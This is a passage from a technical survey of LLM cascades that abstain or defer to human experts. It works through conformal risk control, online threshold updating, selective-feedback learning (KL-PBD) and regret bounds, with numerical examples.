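If the models would get 12% of questions wrong without abstention and the target is 5% of the questions they answer, they must abstain on at least 0.07 / 0.95 = 7.4% of questions. Reaching this minimum requires a confidence score that selects only wrong answers for abstention. If the expert can't handle that many questions, no choice of thresholds will meet the target, and the operator needs better models or a looser target.

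Conformal risk control, the method Kotte analyses, limits the expected loss on a new query. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, apply it to cascades by giving each model a share of the total error limit. They count a model's accepted errors as a proportion of all queries, so the proportions for the different models add up to the total. A model passes if

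(accepted errors + 1) / (test questions + 1) ≤ its share of the limit.

With 318 test questions and a share of 2%, a model may accept at most five wrong answers. Testing each model separately lets the operator see which one fails, unlike a single test of the whole cascade.

The guarantee is weaker than in *Trust or Escalate* because it concerns an average over all the test sets the operator might have drawn. With an unlucky set, the operator can deploy thresholds whose error rate exceeds the limit. Because the guarantee only has to hold on average, an operator using the formula with one model could certify a 5% limit after 19 questions without an accepted error.

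Sun and colleagues carefully separate their data, using 255 questions to construct candidate thresholds, 1,000 to choose between them and 1,020 to certify the winner. But their main results use an error limit of 45%, which is too loose to be useful in practice. The cheapest of their three models got only 25% of the MMLU test questions wrong when it answered all of them, so accepting every one of its answers would have stayed well within the limit. Compared with a cascade that had a single overall limit, theirs accepted 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points fewer errors, which is four to six questions in a test of 300.

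When no model is confident enough, the cascade returns the most confident answer anyway, and their definition of accepted errors also leaves that answer out of the limit, even if it is wrong. The definition makes more sense for a cascade with an expert, who would receive the question instead.

### What breaks a guarantee

All these guarantees assume that future queries come from the same source as the calibration questions. Suppose the exam service has an error rate of 2% on accepted anatomy answers and 8% on accepted pharmacology answers. If two thirds of accepted answers are about anatomy, the overall error rate is 4%, within a 5% limit. If the proportions reverse in the autumn, the overall error rate rises to 6%, even though the models and thresholds haven't changed.

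Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift by calibrating on texts from one group of chatbots and testing on texts from another. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits at all five target levels. This is encouraging, but both groups came from Chatbot Arena and the task stayed the same, so it is little evidence of how the cascade would perform in a service whose users start asking about a different subject.

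Replacing a model, rewriting the prompt or changing the sampling settings also invalidates the guarantee. The operator then has to run the changed system on labelled questions and repeat the certification. Replacing only the base model still changes which questions reach the large model, so the operator has to retest the large model's threshold too.

The operator can also break the guarantee by certifying the thresholds on the same questions used to choose them. Repeated testing can break it too, even with new questions each time. An unsafe setting has up to a 10% chance of passing a test run at 90% confidence, so an operator who tests five unsafe settings, each on new questions, has up to a 41% chance of certifying at least one. To keep the overall chance at or below 10%, the operator has to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and run each test at a higher confidence level, which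 takes more labels.

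## Updating the thresholds from feedback

Thresholds that worked in spring can let through too many errors by autumn, and each recertification takes a new set of labels. The alternative is to adjust the thresholds a little at a time while the service runs. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple rule for this, called adaptive conformal inference. They designed it for systems that output a set of possible labels, but it can be adapted to a confidence threshold:

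new threshold = old threshold + step × (error − target),

where error is 1 if an accepted answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. With a target error rate of 5% and a step of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.0095 after an error and falls by 0.0005 after a right answer. One error therefore cancels out 19 right answers, so the moves balance when one accepted answer in 20 is wrong. If 8% are wrong, the threshold rises by an average of 0.0003 per accepted answer. If 2% are wrong, it falls by the same amount.

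The rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the questions come from. After *N* accepted answers, the moves add up to the total change in the threshold, which gives

error rate = 0.05 + (final threshold − starting threshold) / (0.01 × *N*).

A threshold above 1 accepts nothing, so the threshold can never rise past 1.0095. If it started at 0.70, the error rate is at most 8.1% after 1,000 accepted answers and 5.3% after 10,000. These limits hold even if the questions change from anatomy to pharmacology halfway through. But they apply to the long-run average, so the error rate can be well above 5% for a while after a change.

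A larger step shortens that period. At an error rate of 8%, a step of 0.01 takes more than 300 accepted answers to raise the threshold by 0.10. A step of 0.05 is five times as fast, but a single unlucky error raises the threshold by almost 0.05.

The rule can also get stuck. If the confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones and 12% of answers are wrong, the threshold tends to rise until the system accepts nothing. It then stays there, because only accepted answers can lower it. The operator can prevent this by also lowering the threshold by 0.0005 after every abstention. The target then applies to errors per query (3.4% for the exam service) instead of errors per accepted answer (4%).

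### A target is not a price

Adaptive conformal inference suits an operator who has promised a certain error rate. It is less suitable for an operator who has set a price on errors and reviews, because it controls the error rate averaged over all accepted answers, whereas Chow's rule uses those prices to determine the least confident answer worth accepting.

Suppose the exam service switches to a better model and accepts 800 answers with an error rate of 2%. Since this is below the 5% target, the rule lowers the threshold. The threshold might settle after the service accepts 60 more answers, of which 45% are wrong. The service then has 16 + 27 = 43 errors in 860 accepted answers, which is exactly 5%. But if each error adds 1 to the total loss and each question sent to a pharmacist adds 0.25, a pharmacist should have answered those 60 questions. Accepting the model's answers instead adds 60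 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 12 to the total loss, as much as 12 extra errors.

The bigger obstacle is selective feedback, because updating the threshold requires knowing whether accepted answers were right. User complaints are a poor substitute. If users report half of all errors, the threshold settles where the reported error rate is 5% but the true rate is 10%. If they report none, the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.20 over 1,000 accepted answers.

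Using the pharmacist's labels instead moves the threshold the wrong way. These labels give the error rate among withheld answers, which should be much higher than 5% if the confidence scores are informative. If half of the withheld answers are wrong, the threshold rises by an average of 0.0045 per review and reaches 1 after about 67 reviews.

### Making the thresholds differentiable

Fanconi and van der Schaar update their thresholds by gradient descent on system risk, which repeatedly moves each threshold in the direction that lowers the risk. The gradient is the rate at which the risk changes as a threshold moves. Gradient descent doesn't work with ordinary thresholds because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, raising a deferral threshold from 0.500 to 0.501 usually changes no decision on a small batch of questions.

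Their solution is to replace each hard comparison with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For deferral, this gives

P(defer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (threshold − confidence))),

where *k* sets how steep the curve is. A base answer whose confidence equals the threshold has a 50% chance of deferral, and the chance rises as confidence falls. Abstention uses the same curve, with the answer's uncertainty minus the abstention threshold in the exponent, because this system abstains on a high standard deviation instead of low confidence.

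The soft version of the cascade has three possible outcomes. Write *d* for the probability of deferral, and *aB* and *aL* for the probabilities of abstaining on the base model's answer and the large model's answer:

- P(accept base answer) = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *aB*)
- P(accept large model's answer) = *d* × (1 − *aL*)
- P(abstain) = (1 − *d*) × *aB* + *d* × *aL*

Suppose a base answer has a confidence of 0.45 and the deferral threshold is 0.50. The hard rule would defer because the confidence is below the threshold. With *k* = 20, the deferral probability *d* is 0.73. If the abstention probabilities are *aB* = 0.12 for the base answer and *aL* = 0.02 for the large model's answer, the system accepts the base answer with probability of about 0.24, accepts the large model's answer with probability of about 0.72 and abstains with probability of about 0.05.

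The workshop version of the paper turns these probabilities into a loss for each query:

loss = 1 − [P(accept base) × *pB* + P(accept large) × *pL*] + λc × cost + λa × P(abstain),

where *pB* and *pL* are the calibrated confidences of the two models. Suppose *pL* is 0.80 and the two models cost 1,700 and 13,600 units, as in the earlier cost example. With the settings from the workshop experiments, λc = 0.00001 and λa = 0.1, the loss is about 0.44, ignoring the cost of checking answers. Raising the deferral threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it to about 0.43, so this query pushes the threshold up.

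The steepness has to suit the scale of the quantity that the threshold applies to. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, but the standard deviations in this system are often only a few hundredths. If *k* were 20 for abstention too, an answer with zero uncertainty would still have a 27% chance of abstention at a threshold of 0.05. A steeper curve fixes this and brings the soft cascade closer to the real one, but it also leaves almost no gradient for queries far from the threshold. That may be one reason why the final thresholds depend on their starting values, which Fanconi and van der Schaar list as a limitation.

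### The 1,000-query simulations

In the workshop version, Fanconi and van der Schaar started the deferral threshold at 0.5 and both abstention thresholds at 0.05. They updated all three with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the size of each step, using a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of ten queries. They added only the queries on which the system abstained to the buffer of training data. They estimated confidence with a single YES/NO check. They also started the abstention thresholds of the two single models at 0.05.

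Each simulation ran for 1,000 test questions. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the cascade had lower cumulative system risk than either model alone on ARC2-Easy, ARC2-Challenge and MedMCQA. On MedQA the result was unclear, which Fanconi and van der Schaar attribute to poor confidence estimates. They report similar trends for three other pairs of Llama and Qwen models. The abstract of the NeurIPS version also lists MMLU as a benchmark.

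The result on MedMCQA is surprising, because the confidence scores were not measurably better there than mixing the two models at random. A random mix has a system risk between those of the two models, so it can't beat both, and something else must have helped. Hard thresholds may make better use of the scores than the random deferral in the earlier test did, or the cascade may have abstained differently. Part of the advantage may also not be real if the plots, like the loss, score answers by confidence.

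Fanconi and van der Schaar introduce online updating mainly to replace static policies and cope with changing task difficulty, but the workshop simulations don't test this because each used a single dataset throughout. A better test would switch from school science to medical questions after 500 queries, with a frozen cascade for comparison. It would probably also have to run longer, because a system that abstains on 15% of queries gets only 150 reviews from 1,000 queries, enough for 15 batches of ten.

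### What the expert's answer corrects

The loss in the workshop version depends on the models' confidences but not on the expert's answers. If a pharmacist reviews ten withheld answers, the gradient is the same whether all ten were right or all ten were wrong. The expert's answers can affect the thresholds only if the operator uses them to refit the calibration curve that produces the confidences.

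If the provider updated the large model and the new version's confidence scores were too high, the pharmacist's reviews would reveal the overconfidence, but the thresholds wouldn't change unless they were refit.

The simplest remedy is to replace the confidence with 1 if the model's answer matched the expert's and 0 if it didn't. Under the original definition of system risk, with an abstention penalty of 0.1, abstaining on a right answer adds 0.1 to the loss and abstaining on a wrong one saves 0.9. One wrong answer therefore balances nine right ones, just as one error balanced 19 right answers under adaptive conformal inference. But the sigmoid gives most weight to queries near the threshold, so the threshold's upward and downward moves balance when about 10% of borderline answers are wrong, whatever the error rate among all accepted answers. For a threshold on confidence, this condition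 is Chow's rule.

Individual labels are noisier than calibrated confidences, so this version would need smaller steps or larger batches. It would also need labels from both sides of the threshold, but experts only label withheld answers.

### A buffer without the large model's successes

Keeping only abstained queries makes sense if the update needs the expert's answer. But a loss that uses only confidence can be computed for any query that both models have answered. The operator could therefore add accepted answers to the buffer without paying for expert review, and leaving them out biases the estimate of when deferral is worthwhile.

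Suppose the exam service defers 100 questions of a certain kind. It accepts the large model's answer to 70, with 5 errors, and sends the other 30 to the pharmacist. At the exam service's prices, the total loss is 100 × 0.02 + 5 + 30 × 0.25 = 14.5. Sending all 100 questions directly to the pharmacist would have given a loss of 25, so calling the large model was worthwhile.

The buffer contains only the 30 questions that reached the pharmacist. For those questions, the large-model calls and the reviews cost 0.6 + 7.5 = 8.1, whereas going directly to the pharmacist would have cost 7.5. Every call to the large model therefore looks wasted, because the buffer omits the calls that avoided a review.

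Even with the other queries added, an operator lacks the large model's confidence on questions where the system accepts the base answer or sends the question directly to the expert, because it doesn't call the large model in those cases. The operator could fill this gap by occasionally calling the large model on such questions. At 20 cents per call, calling it on one in ten of them would add an average of 2 cents per question.

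### How the loss can end the learning

The workshop loss has the flaw described earlier, in that it charges for a missing correct answer whenever the system abstains and then adds λa on top. This affects the learning as well as the final score. For an answer with confidence *p*, a small increase in the probability of abstention changes the loss in proportion to

*p* + λa.

This is always positive, so every query pushes the abstention thresholds up, towards less abstention, even when the answer is almost certainly wrong.

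The first update could stop abstention altogether. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its first step is almost exactly the learning rate. With a rate of 0.05, an abstention threshold that starts at 0.05 would move to about 0.10. In the earlier example with 100 calibration labels, no answer had a standard deviation above 0.055. A system like that would never abstain again after the first batch of ten reviews, and it would receive no more feedback because only abstentions add to the buffer.

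This follows from the printed formula and settings, and real standard deviations may be larger than in the example. The poster for the NeurIPS version defines system risk differently, counting only errors in answers that reach the user, and doesn't print the soft loss. The criticism therefore applies to the workshop version, and to the later experiments only if their code minimised the same loss.

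Under the poster's definition, the effect of a little more abstention is proportional to

λa − (1 − *p*).

At λa = 0.1, answers with a confidence below 0.90 move the thresholds towards more abstention, and the rest move them towards less. The workshop formula can be corrected to give the same result by adding P(abstain) to the expected number of correct answers, which counts the expert's answers as correct.

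The step size would still be too large. A first step of 0.05 moves the abstention threshold from 0.05 either to 0.10, where the example system accepts everything, or to zero, where it sends everything to the expert. A threshold on standard deviation needs a much smaller learning rate than a threshold on confidence.

An operator with only three thresholds may not need gradients. The operator can instead rerun the pre-deployment grid search each week on the most recent records. Grid search uses the real thresholds instead of soft ones and has no learning rate or steepness to choose. Like the other methods that measure actual errors, it needs labels for accepted answers, and the operator has to decide how quickly to discard old records.

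### Learning from a large model's answers

The operator can get labels much more cheaply by treating the large model's answer as correct. A large-model call at 20 cents costs a tenth as much as a $2 review. In Bouchard's benchmarks, the best model cost at most 0.15 cents per query. At that price, $2 buys over 1,300 calls.

*Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (2024) uses this approach for tasks where similar inputs keep arriving. The cascade starts with very simple models, such as logistic regression, and ends with a large language model. It learns a deferral policy that assigns each input to a model. Whenever a query reaches the large model, the large model's answer also becomes a training example for the smaller ones. The small models therefore improve during use, whereas Fanconi and van der Schaar's updates change only the thresholds.

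The small models and the deferral policy have to be learned together. At the start, the small models are inaccurate and the large model has to answer most queries. As the small models improve, their answers to the same kinds of query become safe to accept, so a deferral policy fitted in the first week would soon send too many queries to the large model. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* treats each query as a short sequence of decisions, in which the system either accepts the current model's answer or uses more compute to continue to the next one. It frames learning as imitation of the large model and gives an algorithm with sublinear regret.

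Across four benchmarks, the cascade was about as accurate as the large language model and cut the cost of running it by up to 90%. If the small models cost almost nothing, a 90% saving means the large model answered about one query in ten. The method also performed well when the inputs changed during the stream, which Fanconi and van der Schaar's workshop simulations did not include.

These savings depend on the task. Logistic regression can learn to sort messages into a few categories from a few thousand examples, but it can't learn to answer pharmacology questions that way. The exam service would have to fine-tune a small language model instead, which takes more examples and more computation.

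Imitation also passes on the large model's mistakes. If the large model is right 90% of the time and a small model gives the same answer on 95% of queries, the small model's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, and comparing the two models' answers can't narrow that range. When both give the same wrong answer, the system records a success and becomes more likely to accept similar answers from the small model.

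A large model's labels can help set the deferral threshold but not the final abstention threshold. Deferral depends on how often the large model would do better than the base model, and disagreement between them is at least some evidence of that. The abstention threshold depends on how often the large model is wrong, which an operator can't measure from that model's own answers. The operator could therefore use cheap model labels to set the deferral threshold and save the pharmacist's answers for setting the abstention threshold.

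Later work, including the online method of Moothedath and colleagues, has continued to use large models in place of human labels. In *C3PO*, Valkanas et al. (2025) tune cascades of language models for reasoning tasks without labelled data, using the most powerful model as the standard to match while limiting the risk of going over budget. They report better accuracy and cost-efficiency than earlier cascades on benchmarks that include GSM8K and the AIME mathematics competition. A mathematics service could use this method to decide when a cheap model is good enough, but it would still need answers from another source to tell when its best model is wrong.

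## Learning when only abstained cases are checked

Under selective feedback, once a system starts accepting a certain kind of answer, it receives no more labels for that kind, so it will not detect the error if it started too early.

### How three right answers can end the learning

Suppose the exam service measures confidence by the agreement among 20 answers from its large model. Its expert price of 0.25 puts the abstention threshold at 75%. At one level of agreement, only 70% of the answers are right, so every answer at that level should go to the pharmacist. The service doesn't know this figure, so it sends the first three for review. From then on, it accepts answers at that level whenever at least 75% of the reviewed ones were right.

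All three answers are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. If they are, the average is 100%, so the service accepts every later answer at this level and the pharmacist never sees another one. Each accepted answer adds 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 to the loss, equivalent to 100 errors over 2,000 answers.

A wrong answer among the first three often only postpones the problem. If two of the three are right, the average is 67%, and one more right answer raises it to 75%. The average only has to reach the boundary once, and given enough questions, it has about an 84% chance of doing so.

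The opposite mistake, underestimating accuracy, is corrected by the labels that the service continues to collect. Suppose 90% of the answers at another level are right, but two of the first three are wrong. The service keeps sending these answers to the pharmacist, and it takes about eight more reviews on average for the observed accuracy to reach 75%. Each review adds 0.15 more to the expected loss than accepting the answer would have, so the bad start adds little more loss than one error.

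A service that fits a single calibration curve to all levels, as Platt scaling does, gets some information about the levels it accepts from the labels at other levels. But those labels come only from withheld answers, so the curve is an extrapolation for the answers that go out without review.

### Acting on a pessimistic estimate

Saketos and colleagues avoid the trap with an algorithm called KL-PBD, in which PBD stands for pessimistic Bellman deferral. In place of the average, it uses a lower confidence bound, which is roughly the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far leave plausible. The bound for a level is the smallest *q*, at or below the average, for which

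*n* × kl(average, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*.

Here *n* is the number of completed reviews at that level, *T* is the total number of queries the system will handle, and the logarithms are natural. The function kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true accuracy of *q* would explain an observed average of *p*:

kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)).

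For 10,000 queries, the right-hand side of the condition is 9.21 + 2.22 = 11.43. If every reviewed answer was right, the average is 1 and kl(1, *q*) is log(1 / *q*), so the bound is

e^(−11.43 / *n*).

After three right answers, the bound is 0.02. It is 0.746 after 39 and 0.751 after 40, so if reviews come back immediately, the service needs 40 right answers in a row before it accepts the level. A level with a true accuracy of 70% has less than a one-in-a-million chance of starting with such a run. If one of the reviewed answers is wrong, the service needs 54 reviews. These requirements grow slowly with the number of queries. A million queries would raise the number of right answers needed in a row from 40 to 58.

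Most algorithms that learn by trial and error use optimistic estimates for options with little data, so that they try those options. Here only abstention produces a label, so pessimistic estimates of the model lead to more data where it is scarce. A level with no reviews has a bound of zero, so a new service starts by sending nearly everything to the pharmacist.

Saketos and colleagues also test a bolder variant, KL-PBD+, which replaces log *T* + log log *T* with

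log(answers seen at this level / answers reviewed at this level).

After three reviewed answers have all been right, KL-PBD+ may accept the next few answers at that level. But each accepted answer raises the ratio and lowers the bound. By the eighth answer, the bound has fallen to 0.72, and the service asks the pharmacist again. If every reviewed answer were right, KL-PBD+ would send 22 of the first 10,000 answers at that level for review, compared with 40 for KL-PBD.

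### A queue in front of the expert

In practice, expert reviews take time. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, each question the system abstains on joins a queue, and the experts finish a random number of reviews in each round. The system is penalized for every error and every abstention, and in each round for every question still waiting.

Their main experiments use penalties of 1 for an error, 0.25 for an abstention and 0.03 for each round of waiting. One question arrives per round, and the expert finishes a review in any given round with probability 0.35, so the expert can handle at most 35% of the questions in the long run.

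The effect on the threshold is easiest to calculate in the last round, when a new question can't delay any later ones. If *b* questions are already waiting, the new one waits an average of (*b* + 1) / 0.35 − 1 rounds. The threshold is 0.75 minus 0.03 for each round of that average wait.

| Questions already waiting | Average wait in rounds | Abstain if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
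| 2 | 7.6 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.09 |

In earlier rounds, the system also has to count the delay that a new question causes for later ones. KL-PBD does this by working backward from the last round, as the priced rule did through three tiers. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold never rises as the queue grows. It also never exceeds the last-round value for an empty queue, which is 0.69 with these prices.

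A user's chance of getting an expert answer therefore depends on when the question arrives. In the last round, an answer that is 60% likely to be correct goes to the pharmacist if the queue is empty, but straight to the user if two questions are already waiting. The queue in these experiments holds at most eight questions, and when it is full the system accepts every answer, even one that is almost certainly wrong. A real service could tell the user that no answer is available, but the model doesn't include this option.

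Saketos and colleagues also simulated a service with ten confidence levels, in which the penalty for an error was eight times the penalty for a review. When the chance of finishing a review in each round rose from 0.2 to 1, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 77% to 99%. These figures count every expert answer as correct.

The queue also delays the labels. KL-PBD counts a review only after the expert finishes it, so it may send a few more questions at a level than it would with up-to-date labels. This effect is limited because the number of missing labels can't exceed the queue's capacity.

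The pessimistic estimates also affect the calculation of congestion costs. When KL-PBD underestimates the model, it overestimates how much later questions will need the expert. It therefore overvalues a place in the queue and may accept an answer that it should have sent for review. Saketos and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty in proving their bounds.

### How fast the extra loss grows

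With immediate reviews, levels below the boundary add almost nothing to KL-PBD's regret, because a policy that knew every level's accuracy would send those answers to the expert too. Nearly all the regret comes from levels good enough to accept, where KL-PBD keeps sending answers to the expert until its bound reaches the boundary. The table shows approximate figures for one such level, with a boundary of 0.75 and 10,000 queries in total.

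| True accuracy | Extra loss per review | Reviews before acceptance | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 79 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 158 | 24 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 1,630 | 82 |
| 0.76 | 0.01 | more than 10,000 | at most 100 |

Near the boundary, halving the gap halves the extra loss per review but quadruples the number of reviews, so the total doubles. Adding up the levels gives the first result that Saketos and colleagues prove. With *K* levels, regret grows no faster than

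*K* × log *T* / γ,

provided that every accuracy stays at least γ away from the boundary as *T* grows. An accuracy exactly on the boundary does no harm, because accepting and abstaining then cost the same.

With a queue, the boundary moves, so γ is the smallest nonzero gap between any level's accuracy and any threshold the fully informed policy uses. Twenty-one levels and eight queue lengths already give 168 gaps in a single round. Some could easily be tiny, which would make the bound very large.

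A second bound covers that case. If the gap is too small to detect within *T* queries, each wrong decision also adds very little regret. Regret is largest when the system only just fails to detect the gap in time, and it then grows roughly as √(*KT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound holds whatever the accuracies are, even if the system also has to estimate how often each level occurs and how fast the experts work.

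A simulation with ten levels, immediate reviews and 200,000 queries shows both effects. The penalty for an abstention was half the penalty for an error, which put the boundary at 0.5. Five levels were above the boundary and five below, all at the same distance from it.

| Gap from the boundary | Regret of KL-PBD |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 998 |
| 0.019 | 1,596 |
| 0.04 | 878 |
| 0.15 | 235 |

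Saketos and colleagues also prove that other methods can't do much better. If a method's regret grows more slowly than every power of *T*, whatever the accuracies are, then its regret must grow at least as fast as log *T* when some level is above the boundary. The condition excludes trivial methods, such as one that accepts everything and has no regret when that happens to be right. With immediate reviews, KL-PBD matches this lower bound exactly in the long run. In the worst case, every method has regret of order √(*KT*) for some set of accuracies, as long as waiting is penalized or reviews are immediate. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to logarithmic factors.

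The upper bounds are much too loose to predict the size of the regret. With the prices and queue used in the main experiments, and with 21 levels and 100,000 queries, one term in both upper bounds is about 5,400 alone. The highest regret that Saketos and colleagues measured for KL-PBD in those experiments was 452.

Regret also rises with the number of levels, because the system has to learn about each one separately. In the same kind of simulation with a gap of 0.08, regret rose from 87 with two levels to 2,225 with 50. An operator could help the system learn faster by merging the 21 levels of agreement into five. But regret compares KL-PBD with a policy that uses the same levels, so it doesn't show how much the service would lose by treating different levels alike.

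### Experiments with 100,000 questions

For their main experiments, Saketos and colleagues drew questions at random from GSM8K, NuminaMath and MedMCQA, and used an answer key in place of the expert. They ran each method 100 times on 100,000 questions. The table shows the average regret for the two Qwen3 models whose agreement scores they had measured.

The "average only" method uses the average of the reviews instead of the lower bound that KL-PBD uses. The "raw score" method treats the share of matching answers as the probability of being right and learns nothing about accuracy. Both take the queue into account. The "fixed cut-off" method also uses the raw score as the probability of being right, but ignores the queue and never changes its threshold.

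| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Average only | Raw score | Fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 756 |
| 4 billion, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 542 |
| 4 billion, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 5,307 |
| 0.6 billion, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 2,229 |
| 0.6 billion, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 8,414 |
| 0.6 billion, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 10,440 |

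KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six cases, although the theorems are about KL-PBD. On MedMCQA, where agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, trusting the raw score gave 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. The larger of the two raw-score regrets, 2,579, is equivalent to 2.6 extra errors per 100 questions, compared with 0.04 for KL-PBD+. On the mathematics questions, where the score is more informative, the raw-score method was competitive and beat KL-PBD in two of the four cases.

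The learning methods compare less favourably over shorter periods. Saketos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 questions and added a third model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The raw-score method then beat KL-PBD in all six mathematics cases and KL-PBD+ in four of them. Pessimism does the most harm at the start, and 10,000 questions were too few for KL-PBD to make up for it. Between 10,000 and 100,000 questions, the raw-score method's regret grew about tenfold, while that of KL-PBD and KL-PBD+ grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4.

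A small service with a reasonably calibrated score may therefore do better by trusting it, but the operator needs labels to check the calibration. None of the rival methods had any labelled questions before launch, so the experiments don't show how KL-PBD compares with a cascade calibrated on a few hundred labels. Saketos and colleagues also put the fixed cut-off at a disadvantage by tuning it as if all 21 levels were equally common. An operator could correct that without labels by recording the scores of incoming questions.

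The individual runs of the average-only method show the selective feedback trap. With Qwen2.5 on NuminaMath, runs abstained on 15% to 31% of questions, and their regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs with fewer abstentions had more regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95 across the nine combinations of model and dataset. Some runs started with representative labels and did extremely well, but in others a few lucky answers caused the system to permanently accept a bad level.

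Ignoring the queue increased regret even more than trusting a bad score did. Saketos and colleagues tested a method much like KL-PBD that assigns every review a fixed penalty of 0.25, however many questions are waiting. On MedMCQA with the 4-billion-parameter model, its regret was 7,611, compared with 100 for KL-PBD and 2,579 for the raw-score method. In a separate test with 50,000 questions and a completion chance of 0.2 per round, the queue was full about half the time for methods of this kind. When reviews were immediate, the fixed-penalty method was nearly as good as KL-PBD, with a regret of 158 compared with 113. An operator whose experts always have spare capacity can therefore leave out the queue calculation.

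### Independent questions and a perfect expert

The theorems assume that questions arrive independently from one fixed source. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) explains why this kind of learning needs an assumption like this. Suppose questions lie on a line and the right answer changes from A to B at an unknown point. An adversary can place each new question halfway between the closest questions known to have answers A and B. The system then has to pay the expert nearly every time or guess with a substantial chance of error, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of questions.

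Nobody is likely to attack an exam service this way, but a model update could cause a similar problem. Suppose an update lowers the accuracy at a level from 90% to 60% after KL-PBD's bound has cleared the highest threshold. The service keeps accepting those answers and receives no labels that would reveal the change. KL-PBD+ returns to accepted levels, but less and less often. In the earlier example with only right answers, about 3,500 answers separate its 22nd and 23rd reviews. Random audits of accepted answers would catch the change sooner.

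The assumption that the expert is always right also matters. If the pharmacist gets 5% of questions wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time agrees with the pharmacist on little more than 76%, barely above the boundary of 0.75. The service would then pay for many unnecessary reviews before accepting the level. *A Query Is Not a Commitment: Learning to Correct Expert Answers in Online Deferral* (2026) addresses experts who need correcting.

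### Other models of learning from an expert

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies selective feedback without assuming that questions are independent. In its main example, a small device answers easy requests itself and sends hard ones to a larger model in the cloud, whose answers are treated as correct. The setup therefore has a single upper tier, which can be either a larger model or a human.

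The basic algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate rules, each of which gives an answer or abstains on every input. It removes a rule as soon as a label shows that the rule would have made a mistake. When the remaining rules disagree, the algorithm abstains with a small probability *p* and otherwise gives an answer from one of them. The random abstentions provide labels even when some rule would give an answer.

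With 10,000 questions and *p* = 0.01, this adds at most about 100 abstentions on average, and a bad rule can make about 100 mistakes before a label shows that it is bad. With *p* = 0.1, the figures are 1,000 abstentions and 10 mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that any system that keeps its mistakes to around *T*^μ, where μ is between 0 and 1, must allow around *T*^(1−μ) excess abstentions.

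The guarantee holds even against an adversary, because the list of rules is finite and an adversary can exploit each bad rule only for a limited time. But the guarantee is relative to the best rule on the list that never makes a mistake. On MedMCQA, even the unanimous answers of the 4-billion-parameter model are wrong 21% of the time, so a mistake-free rule based on agreement alone would have to abstain on everything. The result is more useful for tasks in which some inputs are easy enough for the model to answer without mistakes.

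*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) studies a fixed total budget for consulting a human. According to Saketos and colleagues, the system also gets feedback on its own automated predictions, so it avoids the selective feedback problem. This suits a business that eventually sees results, such as a lender that learns who repaid. The setting has only one model, with no larger model to defer to.

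*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) focuses on congestion in human review. It cites 2023 figures from Facebook of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. In the paper's setting, an algorithm decides whether to keep or remove each post, whether to send it for human review, and which waiting post to review next. It has no second model to defer to. The algorithm learns the true harm of a post only after a review, and its own decisions determine how long reviews take.

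Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends a post for review if the expected loss from deciding without a human exceeds the estimated loss from the delay. They show that optimism about the value of a review is not enough for the algorithm to learn. When the queue is long, a review may not be worthwhile for the post itself, even though the system still doesn't know whether to keep or remove posts of that type and a label would help with all later ones. The algorithm therefore sends some posts for review mainly to get labels. It gives these posts priority and allows at most one to wait at a time. KL-PBD has a simpler problem because its only alternative to abstaining is to return the model's answer.

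This model is more realistic than that of Saketos and colleagues because the arrival rate and the number of reviewers can change over time. However, its guarantee is weaker in that the average regret per round does not shrink to zero, and part of the bound grows with the square root of the time a post stays online. This is partly because the comparison policy never has to wait in a queue.

The system of Réveillard and colleagues answers questions with stored answers instead of a language model. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of *d* numbers that represents its meaning, and learns which stored answer applies. Their most cautious algorithm answers only if the new question lies between earlier ones for which the expert gave the same answer. If the questions that share an answer form a region without dents or holes, this algorithm is never wrong.

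The regret of this algorithm grows as (log *T*)^*d*, where *T* is the number of questions and *d* is the number of dimensions used to represent each one. For 10,000 questions, (log *T*)^*d* is about 780 with three dimensions and over 66,000 with five, which is more than the number of questions. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the guarantee is of little use for them. Réveillard and colleagues therefore add a version that guesses more often, and it did better than the other methods they tested on real question-answering data. This approach could suit a support desk that repeatedly answers the same few hundred questions.

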